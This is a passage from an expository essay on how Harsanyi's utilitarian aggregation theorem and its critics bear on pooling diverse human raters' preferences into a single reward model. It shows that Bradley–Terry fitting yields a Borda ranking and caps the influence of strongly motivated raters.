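The weighting removes most of the effect of the near-copy, but it doesn't restore independence. If A, B and C have equal weights, adding C still cuts A's lead over B from 0.85 to 0.16, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B. The developer also has to decide what counts as close. B and C give the same advice in different tones, so they would be near-duplicates under a measure based on advice but not under one based on tone.

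Real reward models can break unanimity too, because the same parameters determine the scores of all responses, so the scores cannot be set independently. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, fitting can rank a response that every rater prefers below the alternative. Fitting selects weights to match all the comparisons together, and the best overall match can reverse a unanimous preference.

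## Harsanyi's case for adding up utilities

The welfarism results of the 1970s single out total utility only if one already accepts a common unit. Harsanyi had earlier tried to justify adding utilities from premises about risk. He conceded at the start of *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that the older idea of welfare as a sum of measurable utilities had not survived criticism from economists who worked only with rankings. He then gave two separate arguments for adding utilities.

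Neither argument conflicts with Arrow's theorem, which is about rules that cover every possible set of rankings. Harsanyi asked only how one society should rank its options, given its members' actual preferences. He also used people's preferences between lotteries, which Arrow's rankings leave out.

Both arguments rely on the expected-utility axioms, the conditions behind the method of measuring utility through gambles. Preferences between gambles must be complete and transitive. Someone who prefers X to Y must also prefer a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the outcome is otherwise Z in both gambles, and the same must hold for any other probability. Economists call this condition independence, but it differs from Arrow's condition of the same name. Finally, if someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z must be exactly as good to them as Y. Anyone who satisfies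 these axioms ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability.

Suppose Ana and Ben both think that no answer is the worst outcome and a perfect answer is the best. Each person's utility scale runs from 0 for no answer to 1 for a perfect answer. Ana is indifferent between Response A and a gamble with an 80% chance of a perfect answer and a 20% chance of no answer, so her utility for A is 0.8. Her utility for Response B is 0.7. Ben's utilities are 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. These are the preferences from the earlier table with new units and zero points. Nothing so far implies that a perfect answer is worth as much to Ana as to Ben, even though it has a utility of 1 on both scales.

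### An equal chance of being anyone

If a poor person recommends an income distribution that favours the poor, nobody else can tell whether the recommendation is impartial. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, use this case to introduce Harsanyi's impartial observer, who doesn't know which position in society they will occupy. Harsanyi sketched the idea in a short note of 1953 and developed it in 1955 and in a book of 1977. In the final version, the observer doesn't know whose tastes they will have either. The argument has three premises:

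1. The observer's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms. They cover lotteries over outcomes such as "getting Response A as Ben, with Ben's tastes".
2. One option is better for society than another exactly when the observer prefers it, given an equal chance of being each person.
3. When the observer is certain to be a particular person, the observer's preferences match that person's. Harsanyi called this the principle of acceptance.

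It follows that society should rank options by average utility, on some choice of scale for each person. The third premise tells the observer that getting A as Ana is as good as an 80% chance of a perfect answer as Ana. But the observer must also compare Ana's outcomes with Ben's. Suppose the observer's own utilities are 0.3 for being Ana with no answer and 0.5 for being Ana with a perfect one, and 0.1 and 0.6 for the same outcomes as Ben. Then the calculation is:

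| | As Ana | As Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.46 | 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 | 0.305 |
| Response B | 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.44 | 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 | 0.495 |

This observer prefers B. A second observer might think that much more is at stake in being Ana than in being Ben, and assign utilities of 0 and 0.9 to Ana's two extremes and 0.4 and 0.5 to Ben's. The averages are then 0.565 for A and 0.56 for B, so this observer prefers A. Both observers satisfy all three premises, so an equal chance of being Ana or Ben doesn't determine how much Ana's gains count against Ben's.

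Rawls rejected more of the argument. He denied that someone who knows nothing about their position should treat all positions as equally likely, or should maximise expected utility, and he thought such a person would choose by maximin. Mongin and Pivato point out that one can accept one of these objections without the other. For example, an observer could maximise expected utility but assign unequal probabilities to being different people, and there would then be as many social rankings as there are ways to assign the probabilities. One could also defend equal probabilities as an ethical commitment to equality, but Mongin and Pivato think this defeats the purpose of the argument, which was to rely as far as possible on ignorance instead of ethical assumptions.

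It may also be impossible to do what the observer is supposed to do. Mongin and Pivato write that Alice may share some features of Cleopatra's or Shakespeare's outlook, but presumably not all of them, and not the same ones for both. Once the observer gives up all their own preferences, it also becomes unclear who is making the judgement.

### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's second argument needs no imaginary observer, and he described its philosophical assumptions as "almost trivial". It also has three premises:

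1. Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the expected-utility axioms.
2. Society's preferences between lotteries satisfy them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

The theorem states that society's utility for any lottery is then a weighted sum of individual utilities,

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

where U₁ is the first person's utility, a₁ is that person's weight, and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. The third premise allows weights of zero or less. To make them all positive, we must add that society prefers one lottery to another if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other.

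Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the addition comes from by dividing fruit between two people. The same steps work for Ana and Ben if the system can give them different responses. Compare two gambles on a coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Ana and Ben both get A | Neither gets an answer |
| Second gamble | Only Ana gets A | Only Ben gets A |

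In both gambles, Ana and Ben each have a 50% chance of getting A and a 50% chance of getting no answer. Each is indifferent between the gambles, so society must be too. If society's utility is 0 when neither gets an answer, then its utility when both get A must equal the sum of its utility when only Ana gets A and its utility when only Ben does.

Now suppose that Ben gets no answer whatever happens. Ana is indifferent between A and an 80% chance of a perfect answer, and Ben is unaffected, so society must be indifferent as well. Its utility for only Ana getting A is therefore 0.8 times its utility for only Ana getting a perfect answer. Call the latter *w*(Ana), and define *w*(Ben) in the same way. Then

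society's utility for A = 0.8 *w*(Ana) + 0.1 *w*(Ben),

society's utility for B = 0.7 *w*(Ana) + 0.9 *w*(Ben).

The premises are less trivial than Harsanyi thought. Suppose only one of two people, Ana and Ben, can have a medicine, and giving it to either would be equally good. By the second premise, tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Ana. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives Ben a fair chance. A utilitarian can reply that fairness matters only if it makes somebody better off, but that is close to what the theorem is supposed to prove.

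The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose Ana and Ben both want a friend to confront his brother about a debt. Ana wants the brother to pay and is 90% sure that he will. Ben wants the two to fall out and is 90% sure that they will. If each has a utility of 1 for the outcome they want, −1 for the other and 0 if the friend does nothing, both expect a gain of 0.8. But society has to use a single probability that the brother will pay, and whatever it is, Ana's expected gain equals Ben's expected loss. With equal weights, society is therefore indifferent to a confrontation that both of them want. Mongin and Pivato give the general result, which Mongin proved in 1995. If two people have different utilities and agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prospects, all the premises can hold only if their beliefs are identical. Raters who judge advice by its likely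 effects will often have different beliefs about those effects.

### The undetermined weights

Even if we accept every premise, the theorem doesn't fix the ratio of *w*(Ana) to *w*(Ben), so it allows weightings that favor either option. B is better for the two of them if Ana's weight is less than eight times Ben's, and A is better if it is more. If seventy raters have Ana's utilities and thirty have Ben's, the seventy together gain 70 × 0.1 = 7 from A over B, and the thirty gain 30 × 0.8 = 24 from B over A. A is then better if each of the seventy has more than 24/7, or about 3.4, times the weight of each of the thirty.

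What it means to give people equal weights depends on the units of their utilities. With Ana's utilities measured from 0 to 1, equal weights for Ana and Ben make B win by 1.6 to 0.9. If we measure Ana's utilities from 0 to 10 instead and keep the weights equal, A scores 8 + 0.1 = 8.1 and B scores 7 + 0.9 = 7.9, so A wins. To keep society's ranking the same, we must cut Ana's weight to a tenth of what it was.

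In later work, Harsanyi proposed choosing each person's units so that the weights come out equal. This is always possible, since we can absorb any weight into the unit, but it doesn't tell us which weights were right. Mongin and Pivato object that nothing in the theorem justifies the move. They prefer Harsanyi's 1955 view that each observer brings a personal weighting. Weymark's chapter *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (2012, first published in 1991) accordingly describes both of Harsanyi's results as axioms for "weighted utilitarian" rules.

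The weights are even less determinate when everyone gets the same response. The proof above assumed that any outcome for Ana could be combined with any outcome for Ben. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's own proof also depended on this assumption, though he didn't state it until 1992. The theorem holds without it, but several sets of weights may then fit the same social ranking. If the seventy have identical utilities and always share one response, only their combined weight matters. Giving each a weight of 1 produces the same ranking as giving one of them 70 and the rest 0.

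Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which an outcome becomes no better or worse if people trade levels of well-being. Suppose Ana is at a high level and Ben at a low one. Swapping their levels makes no difference to the total, so moving from the low level to the high one must add as much utility for Ana as for Ben. The same scale then works for both. But applying this principle requires level comparability, because we have to know when Ana and Ben are at the same level, and we can't learn that from choices between responses.

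Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem involves comparing one person's good with another's. John Broome held that it presupposes such comparisons. Richard Jeffrey thought we could derive them from a social ranking we judge to be fair. Jacob Nebel argues that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies them, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree. On their reading, the theorem adds up contributions to society's utility rather than adding Ana's good directly to Ben's, which would be like adding a length to a mass.

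Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial person must act "as if" they compared utilities, even without enough facts to do so objectively. This is a good description of a developer who fits a single score, but it doesn't help the developer choose between weightings, because someone who gives Ana ten times Ben's weight is also acting as if they had compared the two.

### Harsanyi's basis for comparing people

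To choose between weightings, Harsanyi appealed to psychology. In his article on interpersonal comparisons, Harsanyi writes a person's utility as

Uᵢ(A) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ),

where Aᵢ is the person's position, including the resources they have, and Rᵢ lists the psychological characteristics that make their tastes differ from other people's. These come from their genes, education and experience. Since Rᵢ accounts for all the differences between people, the function V is the same for everyone. To estimate how good Response A is for Ben, we put his circumstances and characteristics into V, which amounts to imagining his position with his tastes.

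Harsanyi accepted that we know very little about V and will make serious mistakes, especially about people from other cultures. He replied that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. That is a good answer to Arrow's claim that comparisons have no meaning, but it doesn't fully answer Robbins. As Jevons's argument implies, a version of V that predicted every choice correctly would still do so if we multiplied its values by ten for everyone with Ana's characteristics. Shared psychological laws therefore fix the unit only if we also assume that people with similar minds and bodies feel things about equally strongly. Pigou assumed this, and it is most plausible for hunger, pain and the other "ordinary pleasures and calamities" that Harsanyi had in mind.

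Harsanyi was less confident about cultural tastes. He wrote that if some people claim to greatly enjoy an esoteric form of abstract art that leaves him cold, he may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. He thought that few moral or political decisions depend on such cases. Raters' disagreements about chatbots sometimes resemble the ordinary cases, as when one response would lead someone to take a dangerous dose of medicine. But a disagreement about whether advice should be gentle or blunt is closer to the abstract art case, and no one has a well-tested theory of how much such preferences matter to different people.

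### Whether gambles measure welfare

Amartya Sen raised a different objection, which applies even when only one person is involved. Harsanyi measured utility by people's choices between gambles, but a utilitarian wants to add up well-being. Sen wrote that the gamble-based numbers were important for predicting choice under uncertainty, but that "there is no obligation" to use them whenever one talks about welfare.

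Suppose each person's gamble-based utility is the square root of their well-being, so people are cautious about risking it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare an outcome in which two people each have 5 units of well-being with one in which one has 10 and the other has none. Total well-being is the same, but total utility is 4.5 in the equal outcome and 3.2 in the unequal one. Adding gamble-based utilities here leads to prioritarianism, the view that a gain in well-being matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Under the same assumption, Ana's gap of 0.1 in utility between the two responses would be a gap of 0.15 in well-being (0.64 − 0.49), while Ben's would stay at 0.8. The seventy would then need only 2.3 times the weight of the thirty, instead of 3.4 times, for A to be better.

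Weymark added that the expected-utility axioms concern only which lotteries a person prefers, so any increasing function of a person's expected utility represents the same preferences. If we cube everyone's expected utilities, for instance, each person's ranking of lotteries stays the same, but society's utility is not the sum of the new numbers. The sum in the theorem therefore depends on how we choose to represent the preferences.

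Harsanyi accused Sen of an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation" that used utilitarian formulas while refusing to call the numbers welfare. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves says she thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was right not to accept it. Sen assumed that differences in well-being already have definite sizes, so Harsanyi had to prove that gambles measure them correctly. Greaves argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" didn't refer to one precise quantity. She compares well-being to the size of boxes in a warehouse. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through the door, but "twice the size" could mean twice the side length, face area or volume. If well-being is like this, Harsanyi was free to measure it by gambles, and his dispute with Sen was about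 words.

Broome had made a similar proposal. He suggested that if someone is indifferent between an apple and a coin toss between a banana and a coconut, we can treat the step from coconut to apple as equal to the step from apple to banana, much as we treat objects that balance on a scale as equal in weight. This implies what he called Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it has more expected well-being. The hypothesis is true by definition if gambles define the sizes of well-being, but it looks implausible if well-being already has definite sizes, because it makes a coin toss between doubling your well-being and losing all of it exactly as good as keeping what you have. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, granted that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected-utility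 theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still found the proposal inadequate on normative grounds.

There are other ways to define the sizes. Health economists, for example, ask how many years in a poor state of health are as good as one year in good health. If the answer is four, the poor state gets a value of 1/4. This method assumes that well-being adds up over time, whereas Broome's assumes that it adds up over probabilities. If well-being is indeterminate, as Greaves argues, we may choose either method. The choice still matters, because the methods can rank social options differently.

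Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answered Sen with a proof that doesn't redefine well-being. They start with a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries so that it satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises. The aggregation theorem then implies that a sum of gamble-based utilities ranks riskless outcomes the same way as total well-being. If the outcomes are varied enough, this is possible only if each person's gamble-based utility is a straight-line function of their well-being, so gamble-based utility measures well-being correctly.

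The proof is sound, but a follower of Sen can reject the assumption about lotteries. Suppose everyone would rather have 4 units of well-being for certain than a coin toss between 10 and 0. A utilitarian who maximises expected total well-being would choose the toss for them, because it gives 5 units on average. This violates the Pareto condition, since everyone prefers the certain 4. The assumption excludes this kind of utilitarian, so Fleurbaey and Mongin's argument works best against someone who already thinks society should respect unanimous preferences about risk.

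None of these replies justifies giving everyone's utility equal weight. Fleurbaey and Mongin argue only for weighted utilitarianism, and Greaves calls the objection about weights "well taken" and sets it aside.

### The theorem in alignment papers

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, propose a method for estimating a population's average utility from users' choices between responses. They cite Harsanyi to justify using the average. In an appendix, they list his premises, add the assumption that society treats users symmetrically, and conclude that the sum of utilities is the only rule that satisfies them all.

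The symmetry premise is supposed to give users equal weights. Harsanyi himself added an impartiality premise in his 1977 book. But symmetry between users leads to equal weights only if their utilities are already in the same units. If Ana's utilities run from 0 to 10 and Ben's from 0 to 1, treating the two sets of numbers alike gives Ana's range ten times the influence of Ben's. Aouad and his co-authors get their units from a separate assumption. In their model, each user picks the response with the higher utility after adding random noise, and the noise has the same spread for everyone. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't imply that a preference gap as large as that spread matters equally to every user. Nor does it favour this unit over others, such as each person's range from worst to best outcome, which some economists have used.

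Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use the theorem more carefully. They cite it only for the claim that society's utility is a weighted sum, and they leave the weights as a separate input to their method. They require the weights to be non-negative, which doesn't follow from the indifference premise they cite but does follow from the stronger Pareto condition. Their model still infers each person's utilities from choices by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy, so the weights apply to utilities whose units come from that assumption.

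*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues for adding rewards without relying on Harsanyi. Preference data can fit many reward functions, and the argument requires that the system's best behaviour be the same whichever of them we use. Only a weighted sum (plus a constant) guarantees this. Maximin doesn't, because adding a hundred to all of Ana's utilities can change which option it selects without changing any of her choices. This is a good reason to add rewards if choices are the only evidence, but it depends on what developers can measure, not on what is good for people. It also doesn't favour one set of weights over another.

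Harsanyi's theorem is also about utilities that raters' choices don't reveal. Lambert writes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in theory justifies building reward functions, though he doubts that its assumptions hold for human preferences that drift over time. Their theorem starts from a person's choices between lotteries, but raters choose between two definite responses. Aouad and his co-authors acknowledge in a footnote that their utilities concern outcomes that are certain, whereas Harsanyi's concern lotteries.

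Suppose Carla, the wavering rater, picks a new response D over A 73% of the time, and A over B 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives D a score of 1, A a score of 0 and B a score of −1, so A is midway between the other two. But Carla might much prefer getting A for certain to a coin toss between D and B, because she hates the thought of getting B. Her gamble-based utility for A would then be above the midpoint between her utilities for D and B. Her choices between definite responses are consistent with her preferring A to the coin toss, and also with her preferring the coin toss to A.

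A language model that picks its answers at random gives its users a lottery over responses, so Harsanyi's theorem suits the comparison of trained systems quite well. A system that always writes A has the same average score as one that writes D half the time and B half the time. Apart from the penalty for drifting from the starting point, the two are equally good under the training objective, but Carla would rather have the first. To apply the theorem, a developer would have to ask people which of two such mixtures they prefer, and would still need to decide how much each person's answers count.

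Harsanyi's third argument, which the economist Marcus Fleming had published first, in 1952, doesn't involve lotteries. Its main premise is that if two outcomes differ for only two people, everyone else's situation doesn't affect which outcome is better. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain how to build a utility scale from this. We pick a small improvement for Ann as the unit, find an improvement for Bob that would be equally good, then a second one on top of that, and so on, and count the steps. With at least three people and some technical assumptions, the better outcome is the one with more steps in total. An alignment researcher could cite this theorem without assuming anything about gambles. But each step requires a judgement that a gain for Bob is as good as a gain for Ann, and raters who say only which response they prefer for themselves never make that judgement.

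## How a pooled reward model counts strong and weak preferences

Fitting one score to everyone's choices determines how much weight each person gets, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves unspecified. The weights come from the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model and are easiest to see with only two responses.

### Two responses

Aouad and colleagues use an example with the same proportions as the gentle and blunt responses. Seventy percent of raters prefer A by a preference gap of 1, and thirty percent prefer B by a gap of M. All raters waver, and all have the same choice noise, so those with a gap of 1 pick the preferred response 73% of the time. If σ stands for the logistic function, A's share of all the labels is

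0.7 σ(1) + 0.3 σ(−M).

With two responses the fitted model reproduces this share exactly, so A gets the higher score whenever its share is above one half.

| Minority's gap M | A's share of labels | Fitted lead of A | Average utility of A minus that of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.2% | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 54.8% | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 52.6% | 0.10 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 51.2% | 0.05 | −2.3 |

B gives higher average utility once M is above 7/3, but the model scores A higher however large M becomes. Even if the thirty never pick A, the seventy alone give it 0.7σ(1), or 51.2% of the labels. A's lead shrinks as M grows, which limits how far training moves the system. If β is 0.1, a lead of 0.05 multiplies the odds of A against B by only about 1.6. But by the utilitarian standard, training still moves the system in the wrong direction, and the loss in average utility grows with M.

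To see where the limit comes from, we can work out what each rater adds. A rater who prefers A by a gap of *d* picks A with probability σ(*d*) and B with probability σ(−*d*). The rater's expected net vote for A is the difference:

σ(*d*) − σ(−*d*) = (1 − e^−*d*) / (1 + e^−*d*) = tanh(*d*/2).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. A scores higher exactly when the net votes add up to more than zero. A gap of 1 gives a net vote of 0.46 and a gap of 3 gives 0.91, but the net vote never exceeds 1, however large the gap. In a group of a hundred, the seventy therefore contribute 32.3 net votes for A. The thirty contribute 27.2 for B when M is 3, and never more than 30, however large M is.

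Strength counts under this rule when gaps are small, because tanh(*d*/2) is then close to *d*/2. The next table shows how strongly the thirty must prefer B for B to win.

| Gap of each of the seventy | Gap the thirty need under average utility | Gap the thirty need under pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| 0.8 | 1.87 | 2.81 |
| 1 | 2.33 | No gap is large enough |

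If all raters are close to indifferent, pooling is almost the same as adding up utilities. The two methods differ more as raters' preferences get stronger, and once the seventy's utility gap passes 0.92, the thirty cannot win under pooling, however strong their preference.

We can also express the rule in Harsanyi's terms, as a weighted sum of gaps. A rater with gap *d* then has an implicit weight of tanh(*d*/2)/*d* per unit of utility, which is 0.46 for a gap of 1, 0.30 for a gap of 3 and 0.10 for a gap of 10. The same person therefore has a lower weight on pairs of responses they care more about. Harsanyi's theorem allows any set of weights, but each person's weight must be the same for every pair, so pooling is not a form of weighted utilitarianism.

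### Why the fitted ranking is the Borda ranking

With more than two responses, the model usually can't match the share of labels on every pair. In Arrow's cycle, for example, each of three options beats the next by two votes to one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same shares to explain the problem. To predict a share of 2/3, one option's score must exceed the other's by log 2, or about 0.69. The three differences around the cycle would then add up to about 2.08, but they must always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three options the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

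The fit matches each response's average share of wins, so its ranking is the Borda ranking. Halpern and colleagues' proof assumes unlimited data and lets each response have any finite score. Let P(Y, Z) be the share of raters who choose Y over Z, and let *r* be the fitted scores.

1. On a single pair, the average loss is −P(Y, Z) log σ(*r*(Y) − *r*(Z)) − P(Z, Y) log σ(*r*(Z) − *r*(Y)).
2. If we raise *r*(Y) slightly, this loss changes at the rate σ(*r*(Y) − *r*(Z)) − P(Y, Z), which is the share of wins the model predicts for Y minus the share Y really gets.
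3. At the best fit, no small change to *r*(Y) lowers the total loss, so these differences cancel out over all of Y's rivals. Y's average predicted share therefore equals its average real share, which is its Borda score.
4. Let f(*t*) be the average share of wins that the model predicts for a response with score *t* against the whole set. This is the same function for every response, provided we count a response's comparison with itself as half a win. It always rises with *t*, because a higher score improves the predicted share against every rival.
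5. Each response's Borda score is f of its fitted score, so one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The earlier example with Responses A, B and C illustrates the third step. The fitted model matches each response's average win rate, even though its prediction for every pair is wrong. A actually wins 70% of its comparisons with B and 70% with C, while the model predicts 54% and 86%, which also average 70%. B wins 30% against A and 100% against C, while the model predicts 46% and 84%, and both pairs of rates average 65%.

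Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the third step to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952. All three assumed that the data followed the model, but the proof above works for any set of shares, however much the raters disagree. Rawat points out that direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and trains the system on the comparisons themselves, implicitly uses the same score differences and combines people's preferences in the same way.

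Some developers collect several labels on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting a reward model to these labels ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the example with gaps of 1 and M, this would turn A's 51.2% into 100%, and the labels would no longer reflect how strongly the thirty feel.

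### Rank positions in place of utilities

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated the Borda result for language models and added an identity that shows what happens to strength of preference. It assumes that raters always pick the response they prefer. A response's Borda score is its average rank position over all raters. Its rank position for one rater is the share of responses that the rater likes less, counting ties and the response itself as half. Average utility is calculated the same way, but with each rater's utility for the response instead of its rank position.

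The table below applies the identity to three responses, using utilities from a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues. Ranks are in brackets.

| Share of raters | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 (0.83) | 3 (0.50) | 2 (0.17) |
| 30% | 0 (0.17) | 3 (0.83) | 2 (0.50) |
| 10% | 0 (0.17) | 1 (0.50) | 2 (0.83) |
| Average | 6 (0.57) | 2.8 (0.60) | 2 (0.33) |

The fitted model ranks Y first, even though X has more than twice Y's average utility and 60% of raters prefer X to each of the others. Everyone puts Y first or second, while 40% put X last. The 60% could have a utility of 10 or 10,000 for X, and its rank position among them would still be 0.83. The case also shows that pooling can fail a majority with strong preferences as well as a minority. Halpern and colleagues describe a general tendency to favour responses that most people find acceptable over ones that people either love or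 hate. They mention a standard criticism of Borda voting, that it gives bland options an advantage.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers are more helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US federal grant for students from low-income families. Most customers have high incomes and prefer answers about something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This is slightly better for most users and much worse for low-income students, who may not find out how they could afford college.

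Suppose 80% of the customers have high incomes. Mentioning the grant then gives higher average utility if each low-income student gains more than four times what each high-income customer loses. Few people would doubt that the gain is that large, since the high-income customers only have to read an irrelevant paragraph. The labels still split 80 to 20, and they would split the same way if the low-income students had only a mild preference.

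The distortion from replacing a rater's utilities with rank positions depends on how the utilities are spread out. If they are evenly spaced, the rank positions are too, so the relative gaps are preserved. If they follow a bell curve, moving a response from one standard deviation above the rater's average to two raises its rank position from 0.84 to 0.98, but moving it to three adds only about 0.02. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that pooling underweights very high and very low utilities. They don't think this is always bad, because a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

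They also prove that the Borda ranking agrees with average utility if raters' deviations from the average utility of a response are independent from one response to the next and follow the same distribution for every response. This condition describes careless mistakes reasonably well but differences in taste poorly, because someone who finds one gentle answer useless will probably dislike the next one as well. It also fails in the college example, where people differ far more over the grant than over most other advice.

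Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated a case that breaks the condition, with options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility for an option equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, utility is twice the number for half of the people and zero for the other half. Average utility equals the number for every option, so the options above 0.8 are the best. But their average rank position is only about 0.5, the same as that of option 0.4. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores and differed from average utility.

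The same researchers ran an experiment on real prompts, using a public dataset of comparisons. They arranged the labels so that some marked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, with nothing in the prompt to show which standard applied. Then they tested reward models on pairs consisting of a safe response and a harmful one obtained by a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training. A model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on helpfulness labels and 25.1% for the pooled model. Adding up utilities could also have produced a figure in between, so the result isn't specific evidence for the Borda rule, although the pooled labels did penalise a slightly rude answer as much as instructions for a crime.

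### What wavering adds

Raters who always choose the response they prefer reveal the strength of their preferences only through rank. If their choices are noisy, they also reveal some information beyond rank. Suppose Ben's utilities for three responses are 0, 1 and M, with M above 1. Without noise, the third response has a rank position of 0.83 whatever M is. The noise in the Bradley–Terry model replaces each certain win with a probability of winning, so the third response's position becomes 0.70 if M is 2, 0.81 if M is 4, and 0.83 if M is 10. Its position rises with how much Ben likes it, but never goes above the 0.83 that rank alone gives.

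When Ben's choices are very noisy relative to his gaps, his probability of choosing one response over another is close to 1/2 + *d*/4, where *d* is the gap. His contribution to each score is then almost a straight-line function of his utility, so pooling represents the relative sizes of his gaps most accurately when he is least consistent. But his net votes are then all small, so other raters can easily outweigh him.

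This gives raters a reason to hide their doubts. If one of the seventy honestly picks A 73% of the time, their net vote is 0.46, and they could raise it to 1 by picking A every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues remove the incentive to exaggerate by counting only which option each person favors on each question. This also discards any information about the strength of a person's preference that could be drawn from how often they picked each option.

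Under Borda voting, raters can also gain influence by misreporting how they rank the rivals. In the earlier example, B overtook A after the developer added two versions of C. The seventy could have prevented this by claiming to prefer both versions of C to B.

### Whether the strongest raters are ignored

Real reward models compute scores from features of the response, so Aouad and colleagues ask how pooling combines raters who value features differently. They assume that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of the same features. If *v* lists one rater's weights, or sensitivities, and *x* lists the differences in features between two responses, the rater's preference gap is *v*·*x*, the sum of each sensitivity times the corresponding difference. The reward model uses a single list of sensitivities, *v̂*, for all raters.

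The derivation resembles the Borda proof. At the best fit, predicted and real choices balance for each feature, so the average of σ(*v̂*·*x*)*x* over all pairs equals the average of σ(*v*·*x*)*x* over all pairs and raters. Aouad and colleagues then assume that the differences *x* follow a bell curve centred on zero. A result called Stein's lemma lets us replace the average of σ(*v*·*x*)*x* with the average slope of σ at *v*·*x*, multiplied by *v* and by a matrix that describes how the features vary together. The matrix appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

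*v̂* proportional to the average over raters of *w*(*v*) *v*,

where *w*(*v*) is the average slope of σ over all the pairs that the rater might judge.

The slope of the logistic function at *d* is σ(*d*)(1 − σ(*d*)), which is also the variance of a single choice by a rater with gap *d*. It is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random, 0.20 for someone who picks the preferred response 73% of the time and 0.05 for someone who picks it 95% of the time. Pooling therefore weights people by how variable their choices are, so each unit of a confident rater's utility counts for less.

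Aouad and colleagues' own assumption implies that *w*(*v*)*v* levels off as *v* grows, although they conclude that it shrinks to zero and that the people who care most are "ignored" in the limit. If *x* follows a bell curve, so do the rater's gaps, and their standard deviation *s* measures how strongly the rater feels across all pairs. A rater with a large *s* is nearly certain about most pairs and wavers only when the gap is within a few units of zero. The fraction of such pairs falls in proportion to 1/*s*, so *w* approaches 1/(*s*√(2π)), or about 0.4/*s*. Multiplying *w* by the rater's strength cancels the *s*, so the product approaches a constant above zero.

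| Strength *s* | Weight *w* per unit of utility | Influence, *w* × *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.249 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.40 |

A rater's influence rises with the strength of their preferences, *s*, and levels off at about 0.4. A rater at *s* = 10 has only 1.9 times the influence of a rater at *s* = 1, and raising *s* to 100 adds less than 2%.

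The two-response example, which Aouad and colleagues cite as showing the same behaviour, also has a cap on each person's influence. When M is very large, A's share is 51.2%, whereas it would be 73%, the share among the seventy alone, if the model ignored the thirty. Each of the thirty has a net vote of 1 for B, against 0.46 for A from each of the seventy, but there are too few of them to make up for the cap, so they lose. The bell-curve assumption isn't essential here either, since every label from a rater who always picks the same response still affects the fit.

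The researchers' main point, that pooling doesn't recover average utility, still holds after the correction. To measure the error, they built 200 simulated people from long interviews with real ones and had the language model GPT-4o-mini estimate how likely each would be to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs. The standard fit ranked about 12% of pairs differently from the simulated people's average utility. When the researchers increased the variance in people's utilities twelvefold, the figure rose to 18%.

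They also tried a different loss, designed only to rank the majority's choice higher in each pair, which reduced the disagreement from 12% to about 8%. This loss recovers the average ranking if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. It wouldn't help the thirty, whose strong preferences make the spread lopsided, because A still gets more than half of the labels.

### Strong preferences and careful raters

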